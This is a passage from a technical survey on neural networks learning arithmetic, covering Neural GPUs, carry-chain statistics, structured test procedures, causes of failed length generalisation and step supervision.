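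Each step takes little computation because the agent's controller only multiplies a short list of numbers by three small tables. The controller for binary multiplication needs 1,312 multiply-adds per step, so a 1,000-bit product takes 2 × 10¹⁰, a twenty-fifth of what the 2015 Neural GPU needs. The search also took few runs. Papazov and colleagues tried nine training schedules for each arithmetic task, and between two and five of them reached the test limit, so a success took about two to five runs.

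The second system is the learned cellular automaton in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. Its grid has 2n × n cells for n-bit numbers, or 33.6 million cells at 4,096 bits. It updates every cell 4,106 times, for 1.4 × 10¹¹ cell updates. Each update takes 304 multiply-adds, so the total is 4.2 × 10¹³ multiply-adds. The work grows as n³, and above about 800 bits it exceeds that of the 2015 Neural GPU. About half of the updates go to columns that have already emptied, so a more careful program could skip them. A separate program has to compute the n² bit products that fill the grid, but these add almost nothing to the total.

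Training, by contrast, took 15 seconds, and someone who needs only a few products might prefer this network to a Neural GPU for that reason alone. Nine of ten seeds succeeded even with 161 weights, and three of ten succeeded with 81.

### Total work and elapsed time

Work is the total number of operations a method performs. Depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation must wait for the previous one. A machine that performs P operations at once needs at least work/P units of time, and never less than the depth. The table compares the networks on two 1,000-bit numbers.

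| Network | Multiply-adds | Updates in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 Neural GPU, m = 24 | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | 4,002 |
| 2017 redesign, m = 96 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 2,001 |
| Learned cellular automaton | 6 × 10¹¹ | about 1,000 |
| Learned grid agent | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 15,012,991 |

A Neural GPU can use a large chip well because each update here contains over 100 million multiply-adds that don't depend on each other. With unlimited hardware, its running time would grow in proportion to n. On a real chip, the time grows this way for short inputs, where starting each operation probably takes longer than the arithmetic. Once an update is large enough to keep the chip busy, the time grows with n², as the total work does. The first network in the table would take a little under a second on the GTX 970.

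The grid agent does the least work, but its steps must run one after another, so a larger chip wouldn't speed it up. At a microsecond per step it would take 15 seconds. Papazov and colleagues also extract a table of rules from the trained controller, and a program that looks up each action in that table would probably finish in under a second.

During training, a computer can process the agent's steps in parallel. The expert's record lists every symbol the agent will read, and each symbol selects a fixed table, so the state after many steps is a product of known tables. The computer can multiply neighbouring tables in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 13 rounds for 8,192 steps. This increases the total work, because multiplying two 32 × 32 tables takes 32 times as many multiply-adds as multiplying a table by a list. When the agent runs on its own, the next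 symbol depends on where it has just moved, so this shortcut does not work.

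## Testing on longer, harder and unusual inputs

Researchers usually test trained networks on random inputs, often far longer than those in training. For arithmetic, this is a poor way to find the inputs a network gets wrong, because even very long random sums rarely contain a long carry chain, and trained Neural GPUs fail most consistently on long carry chains.

### How rare long carry chains are

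*The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) builds addition tests from three kinds of column. In decimal, a column generates a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more, propagates any carry arriving from the right if they add up to 9, and stops it if they add up to 8 or less. In binary, 1 + 1 generates a carry, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 propagate one, and 0 + 0 stops it.

*Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) defines a carry chain of length k as k neighbouring columns in which the rightmost generates a carry and the other k − 1 propagate it. In 4998 + 0003 = 5001, the units column generates a carry, the tens and hundreds propagate it, and the thousands column stops it, so the chain has length 3.

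In a random binary sum, a column generates a carry with probability 1/4 and propagates one with probability 1/2. The probability that a chain of at least k columns starts at a given place is therefore

1/4 × (1/2)^(k − 1) = 1/2^(k + 1)

An n-bit sum has n − k + 1 places where such a chain can start. For 100-bit numbers and k = 20, the probability of a chain is about 81/2²¹, or one sum in 26,000. The common shortcut n/2^(k + 1) gives about one in 21,000 because it counts all 100 places. In decimal, a column generates a carry with probability 0.45 and propagates one with probability 0.1, so a random 100-digit sum has a chain of 7 or more columns with probability of about 94 × 0.45 × 0.1⁶, or one in 24,000.

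| Numbers | Chain of at least | Share of random sums |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 10 | 1 in 23 |
| 100 bits | 15 | 1 in 760 |
| 100 bits | 20 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 100 bits | 30 | 1 in 30 million |
| 100 decimal digits | 4 | 1 in 23 |
| 100 decimal digits | 5 | 1 in 230 |
| 100 decimal digits | 7 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 100 decimal digits | 10 | 1 in 24 million |

A network that fails on every carry chain of five or more decimal digits can still get 99.6% of random 100-digit sums right. A tester needs about 78,000 random 100-bit sums to have a 95% chance of including at least one carry chain of 20 or more bits.

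The longest carry chain grows surprisingly slowly as the numbers get longer. The designers of early computers studied its length because it determines how long some parallel adders take. In 1946 Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann showed that the average length for n-bit numbers is at most log₂ n + 1. Izsak and Pippenger give a more exact formula, by which the average is about 6 for 100-bit numbers and 10 for 2,000-bit numbers.

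This affects how to interpret the 2015 Neural GPU's best result. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it on 10,000 random sums of each length up to 20 bits, and about 54 of the 20-bit sums should contain a carry chain of 10 or more bits. A random 2,000-bit sum is 100 times as long, but its longest carry chain is usually no longer than some in the training data.

Random products have the same problem. Izsak and Pippenger studied a circuit that multiplies a random number by a fixed odd constant of 3 or more. The circuit first reduces the work to adding two numbers. They proved that for long numbers, the longest carry chain in that addition has the same distribution as in a random sum.

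### Carry tests on the Neural GPU

Price and colleagues trained networks to add, and these got over 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond those in training. On sums built to have long carries, the binary networks typically failed once a carry had to travel more than about 20 places, and most decimal networks became unreliable beyond 6 places.

Price and colleagues tried to fix this by adding such sums to the training data, but their training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in training could travel further. The networks usually got carry chains of 20 digits right and chains of 30 wrong.

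*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) had more success with longer training examples. Its transformers first learned sums of up to 10 digits, then trained for ten rounds on their own answers to longer sums, up to 19 digits. The test set contained at least 500 sums for each length of the longest carry chain. With the answer written lowest digit first, accuracy was close to perfect at every length up to 20. With the usual order, it fell to 80% at length 20. A chain of 20 is only one place longer than the longest training numbers, so the test doesn't show whether these models would manage chains of 30 or 100.

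Price and colleagues also measured how much the carry limit varies between training runs. They trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each trained network began to get more than half of the answers wrong.

| Carry length at which the error rate passes 50% | Share of networks |
|---|---|
| 7 to 9 digits | 94% |
| At least 33 digits | 5.5% |
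| At least 52 digits | 1% |
| 112 digits | the best network |

Hardly any networks fall between the first two groups. Getting a network from the second group takes 18 runs on average, and 53 for a 95% chance of success. Random sums would be of little use for recognising one, because only about one random 100-digit sum in 2.4 million has a chain of 9 or more. A network that breaks at 9 digits and one that breaks at 112 would almost certainly get the same score on 10,000 random 100-digit sums.

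Among the better networks, the share that reaches a given length seems to follow a power law, falling as a fixed power of that length. Price and colleagues extrapolate from this pattern to a rough estimate of 200 million runs for a network that can carry through 1,000 digits. That may be far too high, since a power law drawn through two points in the table gives between one and seven million runs, depending on the points chosen. Even a million runs, at 17 minutes each, would take over 30 years on one card, so searching through seeds is not a practical way to get a network that carries correctly at every length.

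### Easy problems in an unusual form

The networks also fail on problems that involve no carrying. Price and colleagues took a decimal multiplication network that had less than 1% error on random 100-digit numbers and tested it on single-digit numbers, first without padding and then with 99 zeros in front of each.

| Product | Plain | With 99 leading zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | right | right |
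| 2 × 1 | right | wrong |
| 2 × 2 | right | wrong |
| 2 × 3 | right | wrong |
| 2 × 4 | right | wrong |
| 3 × 3 | right | right |
| 3 × 5 | right | right |

The wrong answers were far off. For 2 × 1, the network produced a block of stray digits, mostly 6s, in the middle of a long row of zeros, and the last digit was 7 instead of 2. One trained network, picked at random, failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits in this form. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has a similar weakness and can fail on Sudokus with one empty cell.

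The network also makes more errors on very regular numbers. Price and colleagues tested pairs whose product is a power of the base, such as 10¹⁰⁰, or one less than a power. Small examples are 8 × 125 = 1000 and 27 × 37 = 999. The network failed on pairs of this kind much more often than on random pairs of the same length.

Networks trained from different seeds fail on different zero-padded pairs. Price and colleagues conclude that averaging the outputs of several networks removes this problem, but they don't report the average's error rate. If five networks each failed on 38% of pairs independently, all five would fail on 0.8% of pairs and at least three would fail on 28%. Averaging would probably do better than a majority vote, because the networks that are right agree on every digit while the others make different mistakes.

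Averaging doesn't help with long carries, because almost all the networks fail on them. Given the shares in the table of seeds, about one in 650 groups of five networks would contain three that can carry through 33 digits.

The published tests of Neural GPUs are hard to compare, because they measure different things. The table lists them by the kind of input.

| Network | Random inputs | Structured inputs |
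|---|---|---|
| 2015 design, best of 729 runs, binary | No errors up to 2,000 bits | Not reported |
| Typical binary addition network, 2016 | Over 99% right, far beyond training length | Fails beyond about 20 carries |
| Typical decimal addition network, 2016 | Over 99% right, far beyond training length | Mostly wrong from 7 to 9 carries |
| Decimal multiplication network, 2016 | Over 99% right at 100 digits | Wrong on 2 × 2 with 99 leading zeros |
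| 2017 redesign, best of five runs, binary multiplication | 98% right at 2,000 bits | Not reported |

Nobody has published carry tests for the two networks with the best scores on random inputs, so it is unknown whether they have the same limits. The 2015 network was the best of many runs, and it could be one of the few that handle much longer carries than the rest.

### More operands and longer expressions

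A network can also be tested on harder tasks with short numbers. Price and colleagues' networks did badly on longer products of three binary numbers. Their network for mixed expressions, trained at 41 symbols, got only 30% of answers right at 201 symbols.

The paper prints one 201-symbol expression that the network evaluated correctly. It contains 46 operations, many of them on numbers of one to three bits, and the answer has only 11 bits. If all expressions of that length are similar to this one and errors are independent, 30% correct answers means that each operation goes wrong about 2.6% of the time. At that error rate, a network would correctly evaluate about 79% of expressions with nine operations, roughly the number that fits into 41 symbols. The 30% could also come from a network that gets most expressions right but always fails on certain patterns, such as a division inside a long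 product. Separate scores by number and type of operation would help distinguish these explanations, which a single average can't do.

Transformers also do worse with more operands. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to add two, three or four random numbers between 0 and 999, with a separate model for each number of operands. They tested the models on three kinds of sum that random sampling rarely produces: sums where every column has the largest possible carry, sums where all the numbers share their first two digits (such as 314 + 316 + 311 + 319), and sums where the answer is within 2 of a multiple of 1,000.

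| Test | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest carry in every column | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Same first two digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Answer near a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

On the carry test, the error rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 21. Some of that increase may have nothing to do with carries. Zhao and colleagues required only that each model get more than 97% of ordinary sums right, so the model for four numbers may be weaker in general. For two numbers, sums near a multiple of 1,000 are the hardest of the three kinds, although they look the least unusual.

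One sum in the carry test, 999 + 999, also shows why the definition of a chain matters. It has a carry in every column, but 9 + 9 is 18, so each column generates its own carry whether or not one arrives from the right, and no carry travels more than one place. By Izsak and Pippenger's definition, the sum contains three chains of length 1. A network could get it right by looking at each column and the one to its right.

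### Testing by chain length

Kim and No varied the length of the carry chain while keeping the length of the numbers fixed, to separate the effects of the two. They trained small transformers on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers. These were masked diffusion models, which can fill in the blank digits of an answer in any order and normally start with the digit they assign the highest probability. Kim and No tested them on 10,000 ordinary sums and on 500 sums for each minimum chain length. They measured a chain's length by counting only its propagating columns, and they included runs of these columns that no carry enters.

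They compared three training methods. The standard method hides digits at random. PAPL gives more weight to digits that the model already predicts well, and PUMA trains on partial answers filled in the order the model would use.

| Test sums | Random hiding | PAPL | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Chain of at least 4 | 99.8% | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Chain of at least 12 | 99.6% | 61.8% | 86.4% |
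| Chain of at least 20 | 98.4% | 46.2% | 82.6% |
| Chain of at least 28 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 90.8% |

On ordinary sums, the three models score almost the same. Only about 26 of 10,000 random 32-digit sums contain a chain of 4 or more by this count, so failing on a tenth of those hardly changes the score. On chains of 28 or more, the PAPL model gets almost every sum wrong.

The order in which the model writes the digits also affects its accuracy. When Kim and No made the same trained models write the lowest digit first, the models trained with random hiding and with PUMA got every test sum right at every chain length. The PAPL model still got only 3.0% of the sums with the longest chains right. Tests should therefore use the same output procedure that will be used in practice, because a different one can hide failures or cause them.

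Sums that only appear to have a long carry chain can be harder than sums that have one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three saved versions of a language model on several kinds of sum. The models were most accurate, at 96.8% to 100%, on sums in which a carry passes through every digit, and least accurate, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums whose digits suggest a long chain but don't form one. A test containing only long chains would have made these models look nearly perfect, so a test needs both kinds of sum.

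### Uniform and robust length generalisation

In 2026, Papazov and colleagues named two measures. Uniform length generalisation is the greatest length at which a network gets ten random pairs of numbers right, with both numbers exactly that long. Robust length generalisation also requires the network to get every pair of repeated-digit numbers of that length right, such as 777…7 and 444…4. There are 4 such pairs in binary and 100 in decimal. Their 2025 paper used a similar pair of measures, but its training data deliberately included short repeated-digit pairs. The 2026 training sets contain all pairs of single digits and otherwise only random pairs.

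The two measures can differ a great deal for the same network. All nine training runs for binary addition reached the test limit of 5,000 digits on random pairs, but only five also reached it on repeated digits. In one run with a GRU, a gated recurrent network similar to an LSTM, the uniform score was already 5,000 after 500,000 training updates, but the robust score was only 526 and reached 5,000 after 900,000 updates. In another run, with the paper's own design, the uniform and robust scores were 5,000 and 2,630 after 200,000 updates, fell to 1,258 and 1,062 after 300,000, and both reached 5,000 after 400,000. A researcher who stops training as soon as the uniform score is perfect may therefore stop too early.

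The scoring is strict in that the network must match every symbol the expert writes and every move it makes, so a network that reached the right answer another way would fail. The test is lenient in other respects. Ten correct answers out of ten rule out an error rate above 26% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out a rate of 10%. The search also tries the longest length first and stops if the network passes, so it can miss failures at shorter lengths, a limit that Papazov and colleagues acknowledge.

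A more serious gap is that repeated-digit sums contain no long carry chains, because all their columns are alike. If the digits add up to 10 or more, every column generates its own carry, as in 999 + 999. If they add up to 9, every column would pass on a carry, but none arrives. A network that computed each carry from only the previous 20 columns, as if no carry entered them, would get every repeated-digit sum right. It would probably pass the random part too, because only about one random 5,000-bit sum in 840 has a carry chain longer than 20 columns. The robust test for addition could therefore miss the failure that Price and colleagues found in Neural GPUs.

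This matters less for the networks that Papazov and colleagues designed the test for. Their agent adds one column at a time and keeps the carry in its state as it moves between the numbers, so a long chain needs no more memory than a short one. A repeated-digit sum tests such an agent well because the agent has to repeat nearly identical steps millions of times without its state drifting. In a Neural GPU, the carry has to travel through the cells of the grid, so a long chain is a different problem from many short ones.

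It also makes their comparison with the Neural GPU less exact than it looks. They put the Neural GPU's uniform length generalisation at 2,000 bits for both addition and multiplication, and its robust length generalisation at no more than 20 bits for addition and 8 for multiplication. The 20-bit figure matches the carry limit that Price and colleagues found, but that limit comes from long carry chains, not repeated digits. The 8-bit figure is harder to trace, because Price and colleagues describe their multiplication failures for decimal numbers. The Neural GPU does far worse under the robust standard than under the uniform one, but the figures for the two designs don't measure the same thing.

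### A test procedure

These results suggest a procedure for evaluating a network that does arithmetic. Most of it also applies to other algorithms, though the structured inputs would differ.

1. Test every pair of small numbers, for example all pairs of up to 8 bits, because even networks that do well on long inputs can fail on short ones.
2. Test random inputs at several lengths, such as 2, 10 and 100 times the training length. Count an answer as wrong if any symbol is wrong, and report how many cases there were. If a network makes no errors on N random cases, its true error rate on such cases is below about 3/N with 95% confidence.
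3. Build sums with a chain of a chosen length and score each length separately. In decimal, pick a column whose digits add up to at least 10, make each of the next k − 1 columns add up to 9, and stop the carry in the column after that. Choose all other digits at random, so that the network can't rely on one fixed pattern such as 999…9 + 1.
4. For each such sum, make a twin in which no carry enters the run. For example, 4997 + 5003 is 10000 and 4996 + 5003 is 9999. One digit of the input changes, and every digit of the answer changes with it.
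5. Add repeated-digit pairs, small numbers with many leading zeros, and products equal to a power of the base or one less. For longer expressions, score by the number of operations.
6. Repeat all of this for several seeds and report the whole distribution, including the length at which each network starts to fail. If the tests help to choose the best seed, use a fresh set of inputs for the final score.

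The structured tests need far fewer inputs than a random search for the same failures. Finding 500 sums with a carry chain of at least 20 would take about 13 million random pairs of 100-bit numbers, whereas a structured test builds those 500 sums directly. For the 2015 Neural GPU, testing 500 sums of 200-bit numbers at each of ten chain lengths takes about 10¹⁴ multiply-adds, a sixth of the computation for one training run.

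## Why a network can pass its tests and still have the wrong rule

Structured tests find inputs that a network gets wrong, but a designer also needs to know the cause to repair the network. There are three main causes. The training examples may fit several rules, and training may have produced a wrong one. The network may base its decisions on a quantity, such as a position in the input, that takes new values on longer inputs. Or it may have roughly the right rule but carry it out with small errors that build up over many steps. These causes can occur together, and a network with any of them can still score perfectly on short random inputs.

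### Examples that fit several rules

Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from input-output pairs alone. In his setup, the learner receives a function's values one at a time and guesses a program after each. The theorem depends on his definition of success, which requires the guesses to eventually settle on one correct program.

To see why no algorithm can always succeed, suppose that one can and that it has seen some of a function's values. At least two computable functions fit those values, such as one that is 0 from then on and one that is 1 from then on. They need different programs, so the algorithm must eventually change its guess on at least one of them. A program can search for further values that force a change, add them to the function, and repeat. The resulting function is therefore computable, but the algorithm never settles on a program for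 it. Papazov and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the algorithm can choose which inputs it sees values for.

Even for addition alone, training data that show the steps of the calculation narrow the possible rules but do not determine which one the network learns. Papazov and colleagues train their grid agent on traces, which list the symbol to read, the symbol to write and the move to make at each step. They built two wrong controllers by hand to show what such traces fail to rule out.

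The correct controller for binary addition has 11 states, including the one in which it stops. It begins in a state that moves right across the first number until it reaches the plus sign. The wrong controller replaces this state with four, which count the digits it has passed, from zero to three. If it reaches the plus sign, it continues as the correct controller does, but if it reaches a fourth digit first, it stops. It has 14 states and matches the correct controller step for step on all 196 pairs of numbers with up to three digits. On 1111 + 1, it stops at the fourth step and leaves the input unchanged, while the correct controller writes 10000.

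The wrong controller for multiplication has the correct controller's 32 states plus six that count steps. It produces the correct trace for all 3,844 pairs of numbers with up to five digits, but it stops after six steps if the first number is longer. Training on every possible trace for numbers of up to five digits would therefore not rule out either controller.

Yet training usually avoids such rules. Papazov and colleagues trained networks with two or three times as many numbers in the state as the correct controller has states, which is enough to represent the wrong controllers too. Five of six addition runs still reached the test limit of 5,000 digits, and five of six multiplication runs reached the limit of 1,000. They suggest that their design, its starting weights and gradient descent together favour rules that don't depend on length, but they do not establish why.

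Training may favour the correct controllers because they are simpler, with fewer states, but Papazov and colleagues warn that the number of states may not be the right measure of simplicity. The starting weights may also matter. At the start of training, each symbol tends to leave the state unchanged, which could favour a state that repeats rather than a chain of states that counts. All their runs with this design start that way, so the results can't show how much this contributes. It is also unclear whether the two failed runs learned rules like the hand-built ones.

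### Quantities that grow with the input

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, Yuhang He and Si Wu give a condition under which short examples do determine the rule. They distinguish two kinds of information a network can use. A coordinate is a quantity that takes new values as inputs get longer, such as a position, a count or a time. A coincidence tells the network whether two things are the same, so it has only two possible values however long the input is.

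Two ways of reversing a string illustrate the difference. One network stores each symbol under its position number and looks up the positions in reverse order. If the longest training string has 40 symbols, nothing in training determines what the network does with position 41. The other network adds one to a counter for each symbol it receives. To answer, it retrieves whatever it stored when the counter last had its current value, then subtracts one. Its next action depends only on whether it is receiving or answering, which symbol is arriving and which symbol it has retrieved, not on the counter's value. All eight combinations of these occur in strings of one or two symbols.

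The theorem has a part for each kind of information:

1. If a network uses a coordinate while it answers, then for every training length there is another network that behaves identically on all inputs up to that length and answers differently on some longer one. To build it, change the answer only where the coordinate has a value that never occurred in training.
2. If a network uses only coincidences, the current symbol, and states and stored records from finite lists, some finite length settles the rule. There are finitely many possible rules, and each wrong one fails at some length. A network that is right up to the largest of these lengths is right on every input its memory can hold.

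That length can be very large, because it grows with the number of spare states. He and Wu show that if the correct procedure needs k states and the controller has K, the length is at least K/k − 1, rounded down. A controller with 1,000 states learning a procedure that needs 10 could fit every input of up to 98 symbols and still be wrong at 99. Like the 14-state controller, it can use its spare states to count input symbols and change its behaviour after a certain number.

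They also built a machine on this principle. Its memory consists of three cyclic counters, or clocks, each made of rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions that turn together. No two of these numbers share a factor, so a clock returns to its starting point only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps. The designers supplied the clocks, the exact comparison of their readings, and the rule that a lookup returns the most recent match. They hid the readings from the controller, a gated recurrent network, which learned from inputs and answers how to move the clocks, what to record and which records each lookup should accept.

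After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the machine solved five tasks that no LSTM or transformer in the comparison solved: reversing a string, duplicating it, carrying out pushes and pops, writing every second symbol before the rest, and adding binary numbers. A task counted as solved if digit accuracy averaged at least 99% on lengths 41 to 500. Of the runs that fitted the training lengths, 27 of the machine's 30 met this standard, compared with 12 of 19 for the LSTMs and none of 19 for the transformers. The machine had up to six attempts per seed, compared with three for the other networks.

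For reversal, He and Wu also trained machines on strings of at most five symbols, then replaced the rings with larger ones of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions without retraining. All the machines reversed a string of a million symbols without error. The theory also gives the accuracy when the clocks are too small. With L readings and a random string of n > L bits, the first L answers are right and the rest are right half the time, so the accuracy is (L + (n − L)/2)/n. For L = 60 and n = 500, that is 56%. The measured accuracies differed from this formula by 0.27 percentage points on average.

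In binary addition, all the situations that the correct procedure meets occur in inputs of up to 9 symbols. Yet machines trained on inputs of up to ten symbols learned a rule that matched addition at those lengths and went wrong on longer inputs, more often in the higher bits. Machines trained on up to twenty symbols got 99.2% to 100% of 100-bit sums entirely right. A network can therefore see every situation in training and still learn the wrong rule, if that rule gives the same answers on the training examples.

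The theorem doesn't strictly cover these machines, because the controller's state consists of continuous numbers. He and Wu add noise to the state during training to push it towards a few discrete values.

### Errors that build up over many steps

A network can also have a rule that is right at every step and still fail on a long calculation. Suppose a cell stores a bit as +1 or −1, and each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 steps, the total error has a standard deviation of 1, and the stored value has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. If the errors all have the same sign instead, an error of 0.01 per step can cancel the value after 100 steps.

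Now suppose the cell rounds its value to +1 or −1 after every step. An error does damage only if it moves the value by more than 1 in a single step, which is ten standard deviations and happens about once in 10²³ steps. Rounding erases all smaller errors before the next step can add to them. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* compares this to copying a DVD, which doesn't get worse with each copy as a videotape does, because a slightly distorted 0 or 1 is still recognisable. Functions that flatten out near the stored values have a similar effect, as do the hard functions in the redesigned Neural GPU.

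The network in that paper applies one local rule repeatedly. It learns with continuous values, then runs on discrete symbols. After training on 16-digit sums, it added million-digit numbers without error. That result doesn't show how much the rounding helped, because the local rule and the shared weights may have contributed just as much.

The neural simulations by He and Wu test rounding more directly. They represented each ring of a clock as a circle of simulated neurons, with a bump of activity marking the reading. In one version the bump had a resting place for each reading and drifted back to the nearest one after a small disturbance. It never slipped in 32,000 steps at noise levels up to 0.8. Without resting places, the clocks slipped in 12% of steps at the highest noise level. He and Wu also retrained their machine with a soft comparison, which gives some weight to readings that nearly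 match. Every run fitted the training lengths, but on the tasks that need memory, accuracy at length 500 fell to between 48% and 71%. A soft match is stronger for nearby readings than for distant ones, so it also gives the network a measure of distance, which is a coordinate.

Papazov and colleagues calculate how much error one of their networks can tolerate. Its state is a list of proportions, and in the ideal case one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. Let μ be the smallest lead that the right action has over any other in this ideal case. If the state differs from the ideal by at most ε in total, and computer rounding changes each score by at most ρ, the network still chooses the right action as long as

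μ > ε + 2ρ

However, the bound ε has to hold at every step of every possible input. Papazov and colleagues have experimental evidence that it does, but they have not proved it for their trained networks.

Rounding can't repair a wrong rule. The 14-state adder is entirely discrete and makes the same mistake every time. Rounding also fails if the error in one step is large enough to round to the wrong value, and it doesn't suit quantities that aren't limited to a short list of values, such as distances on a map. Because gradient descent needs soft values, designers usually round only late in training or afterwards, and the soft and rounded versions may behave differently. In 17 of 97 attempts with an earlier version of He and Wu's training procedure, the soft machine got at least 99% of symbols right at length 40 but the rounded one did not.

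Errors that compound over a run can be systematic rather than random. In looped transformers, training produces the shrinkage that ruins long runs. In graph networks, an unfamiliar input value pushes the state towards flooding too early.

### Fixed-depth transformers on longer inputs

Researchers have tried many ways to make ordinary transformers add numbers longer than those they were trained on, including reversing the digits, writing out intermediate steps and marking positions in new ways. According to Papazov and colleagues, the best of these methods get more than 95% of answers entirely right on numbers up to 2 to 7 times the training length. Beyond that, accuracy falls quickly.

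Position marking is a plausible cause of the failure, because a position number is a coordinate. But a longer input gives a transformer both unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar distances between related symbols. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separates the two by keeping the context at 256 symbols. The transformers had to copy 10 symbols after a delay of 15 to 25 symbols in training, and after shorter or longer delays in the test. One version used rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates a symbol's numbers by an angle that depends on its position. Another used ALiBi, which lowers the attention score as distance grows, and a third had no position marking.

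All three versions copied accurately at the trained delays. At other delays, the rotary version did worst and the version without position marking did best. A transformer without position marking can still infer order, because each symbol can attend only to earlier ones. Training on a wider range of delays helped all three, but by less than the range grew. Unfamiliar distances alone were enough to cause the failures. The context length never changed, so no position was new, and the test supplied the correct earlier symbols at each prediction, so one copying error couldn't cause the next.

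Theories of what transformers can compute don't yet predict these failures reliably. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with the results of trained transformers, and none explained all the results. Predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy, which often rest on weights constructed by hand that training may never find. Even a correct prediction can have the wrong explanation. According to several theories, transformers can't represent parity, which asks whether a string has an odd number of 1s. But the trained transformers failed to fit even their training examples, which points to a problem with training. The best way to mark positions in the sequence also differed from task to task.

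Another approach is to measure how many settings of the weights would work. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) drew each weight at random from a fixed range and asked how likely the network was to be right on every input of length n. They calculated how this probability shrinks with n for one-layer transformers, then trained such networks on strings of up to 51 bits and tested them at lengths up to 511.

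| Task | Probability of an exact solution at length n | Accuracy at length 511 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the first bit | constant | 100% |
| Say whether 1s are in the majority | in proportion to 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Give the bit at a stated position | in proportion to 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| Say whether the number of 1s is odd | 0 at all but short lengths | not trained |

The lookup task does badly because tiny errors in the weights grow with the position. The network should give its highest attention score to the requested position, k. The score of a position Δ places further on differs from it by

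Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ)

Here χ, ℓ, φ and δ are numbers that depend on the weights. The difference has to be negative for every Δ other than 0, so the first bracket should be close to 0 and the second below 0. For example, let χ = 0.0001, ℓ = φ = 0 and δ = −1.

| Requested position | Position with the highest score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 101 |
| 200 | 204 |
| 400 | 417 |

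A network with these weights gives the highest score to the right place throughout the training range and somewhat beyond it. Here the error grows without repeated steps, because a single layer multiplies it by a coordinate.

Zhu and Chiang then limited the part of the calculation that makes the error grow with k². The probability of an exact solution now shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, and mean accuracy at length 511 rose from 60% to about 85%. Guessing gives 50%, so if a network guesses whenever it looks in the wrong place, it found the right place about 19% of the time before the change and 70% after.

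The link between this probability and accuracy is only approximate. One majority network did slightly better than another whose probability shrinks more slowly, and gradient descent doesn't pick weights uniformly at random. The task is also a lookup with no arithmetic, so the study doesn't show that the same change would help with long sums.

### Telling the causes apart

A few experiments help to separate the explanations.

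| Experiment | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the training examples | The network still makes errors | Training has not found any rule that fits |
| Shift every position or step number on short inputs | Answers change | The network uses a coordinate |
| Round the state, or compute with higher precision | The network works on longer inputs | Errors build up over the steps |
| Add somewhat longer training examples | The point of failure moves about as far as the examples do | The examples leave the rule open |

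He and Wu tried the shift on machines that received the step number as an extra input. They used strings of 31 to 40 symbols and raised the step number by up to 460. On arithmetic modulo 5, every machine changed between 33% and 55% of its answers, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. On reversal, duplication, and pushes and pops, the machines changed at most 0.05% of their answers and made no errors at length 500. The shift predicted failure at length 500 from short strings alone. It also showed that a network with access to a coordinate, such as the step number, doesn't necessarily use it.

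The Neural GPU's trouble with long carries fits more than one explanation. If the decimal networks trained on random sums of up to 20 digits, they saw few long carries, since only about one 20-digit sum in 160,000 has a chain of 7 or more. The training data would then have given them little evidence of how to handle longer chains, which could also explain why the limit varied so much between seeds. Adding sums with long carries to the training data raised the limit only to about the length of the carries in the new examples, which again suggests that the examples fit more than one rule.

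But a carry signal that fades slightly in each cell would give the same result. Training would make the signal strong enough to cross the 20 cells that the longest of those examples required, but nothing would make it strong enough to cross 30. In a trained network, rounding the carry values after each update would help distinguish a fading signal from a wrong rule. If the carry then travelled further, the signal was fading. If it still stopped at the same place, the learned rule is probably wrong.

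## Training on the steps of a calculation and proving the result

Step supervision means training a network on the intermediate steps of a calculation as well as the answers. It excludes many wrong methods that would still give the right answers on the training examples. It also divides a long calculation into short pieces. With some designs, a person can check every kind of piece and prove that the network, or a program extracted from it, is correct on inputs of every length.

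### How much of the calculation to show

The hints in the CLRS benchmark are one form of step supervision. For arithmetic, researchers have shown networks more or less of the calculation.

| Network | What training shows | What the network has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU | The answer | The whole procedure |
| Grid agent | Each symbol read, each symbol written and each move | The internal states behind these actions |
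| Recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter | Each action, and each call to or return from a named subprogram | Which action or call should come next |
| Learned cellular automaton | The whole grid before and after one step | The rule for a single step |

In 2025 Hou and colleagues trained transformers on complete records of a Turing machine, including its internal state at every step. Papazov and colleagues argued the same year that this makes the task trivial, because the transformer only has to memorise an algorithm it has been given.

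### Programs that call themselves

Reed and de Freitas introduced the Neural Programmer-Interpreter in 2015. Its controller is an LSTM that reads a few cells of a scratch pad and either calls a subprogram or returns to the program that called the current one. To add numbers, for example, one subprogram adds a column and another moves one column to the left. The training records list these calls in order.

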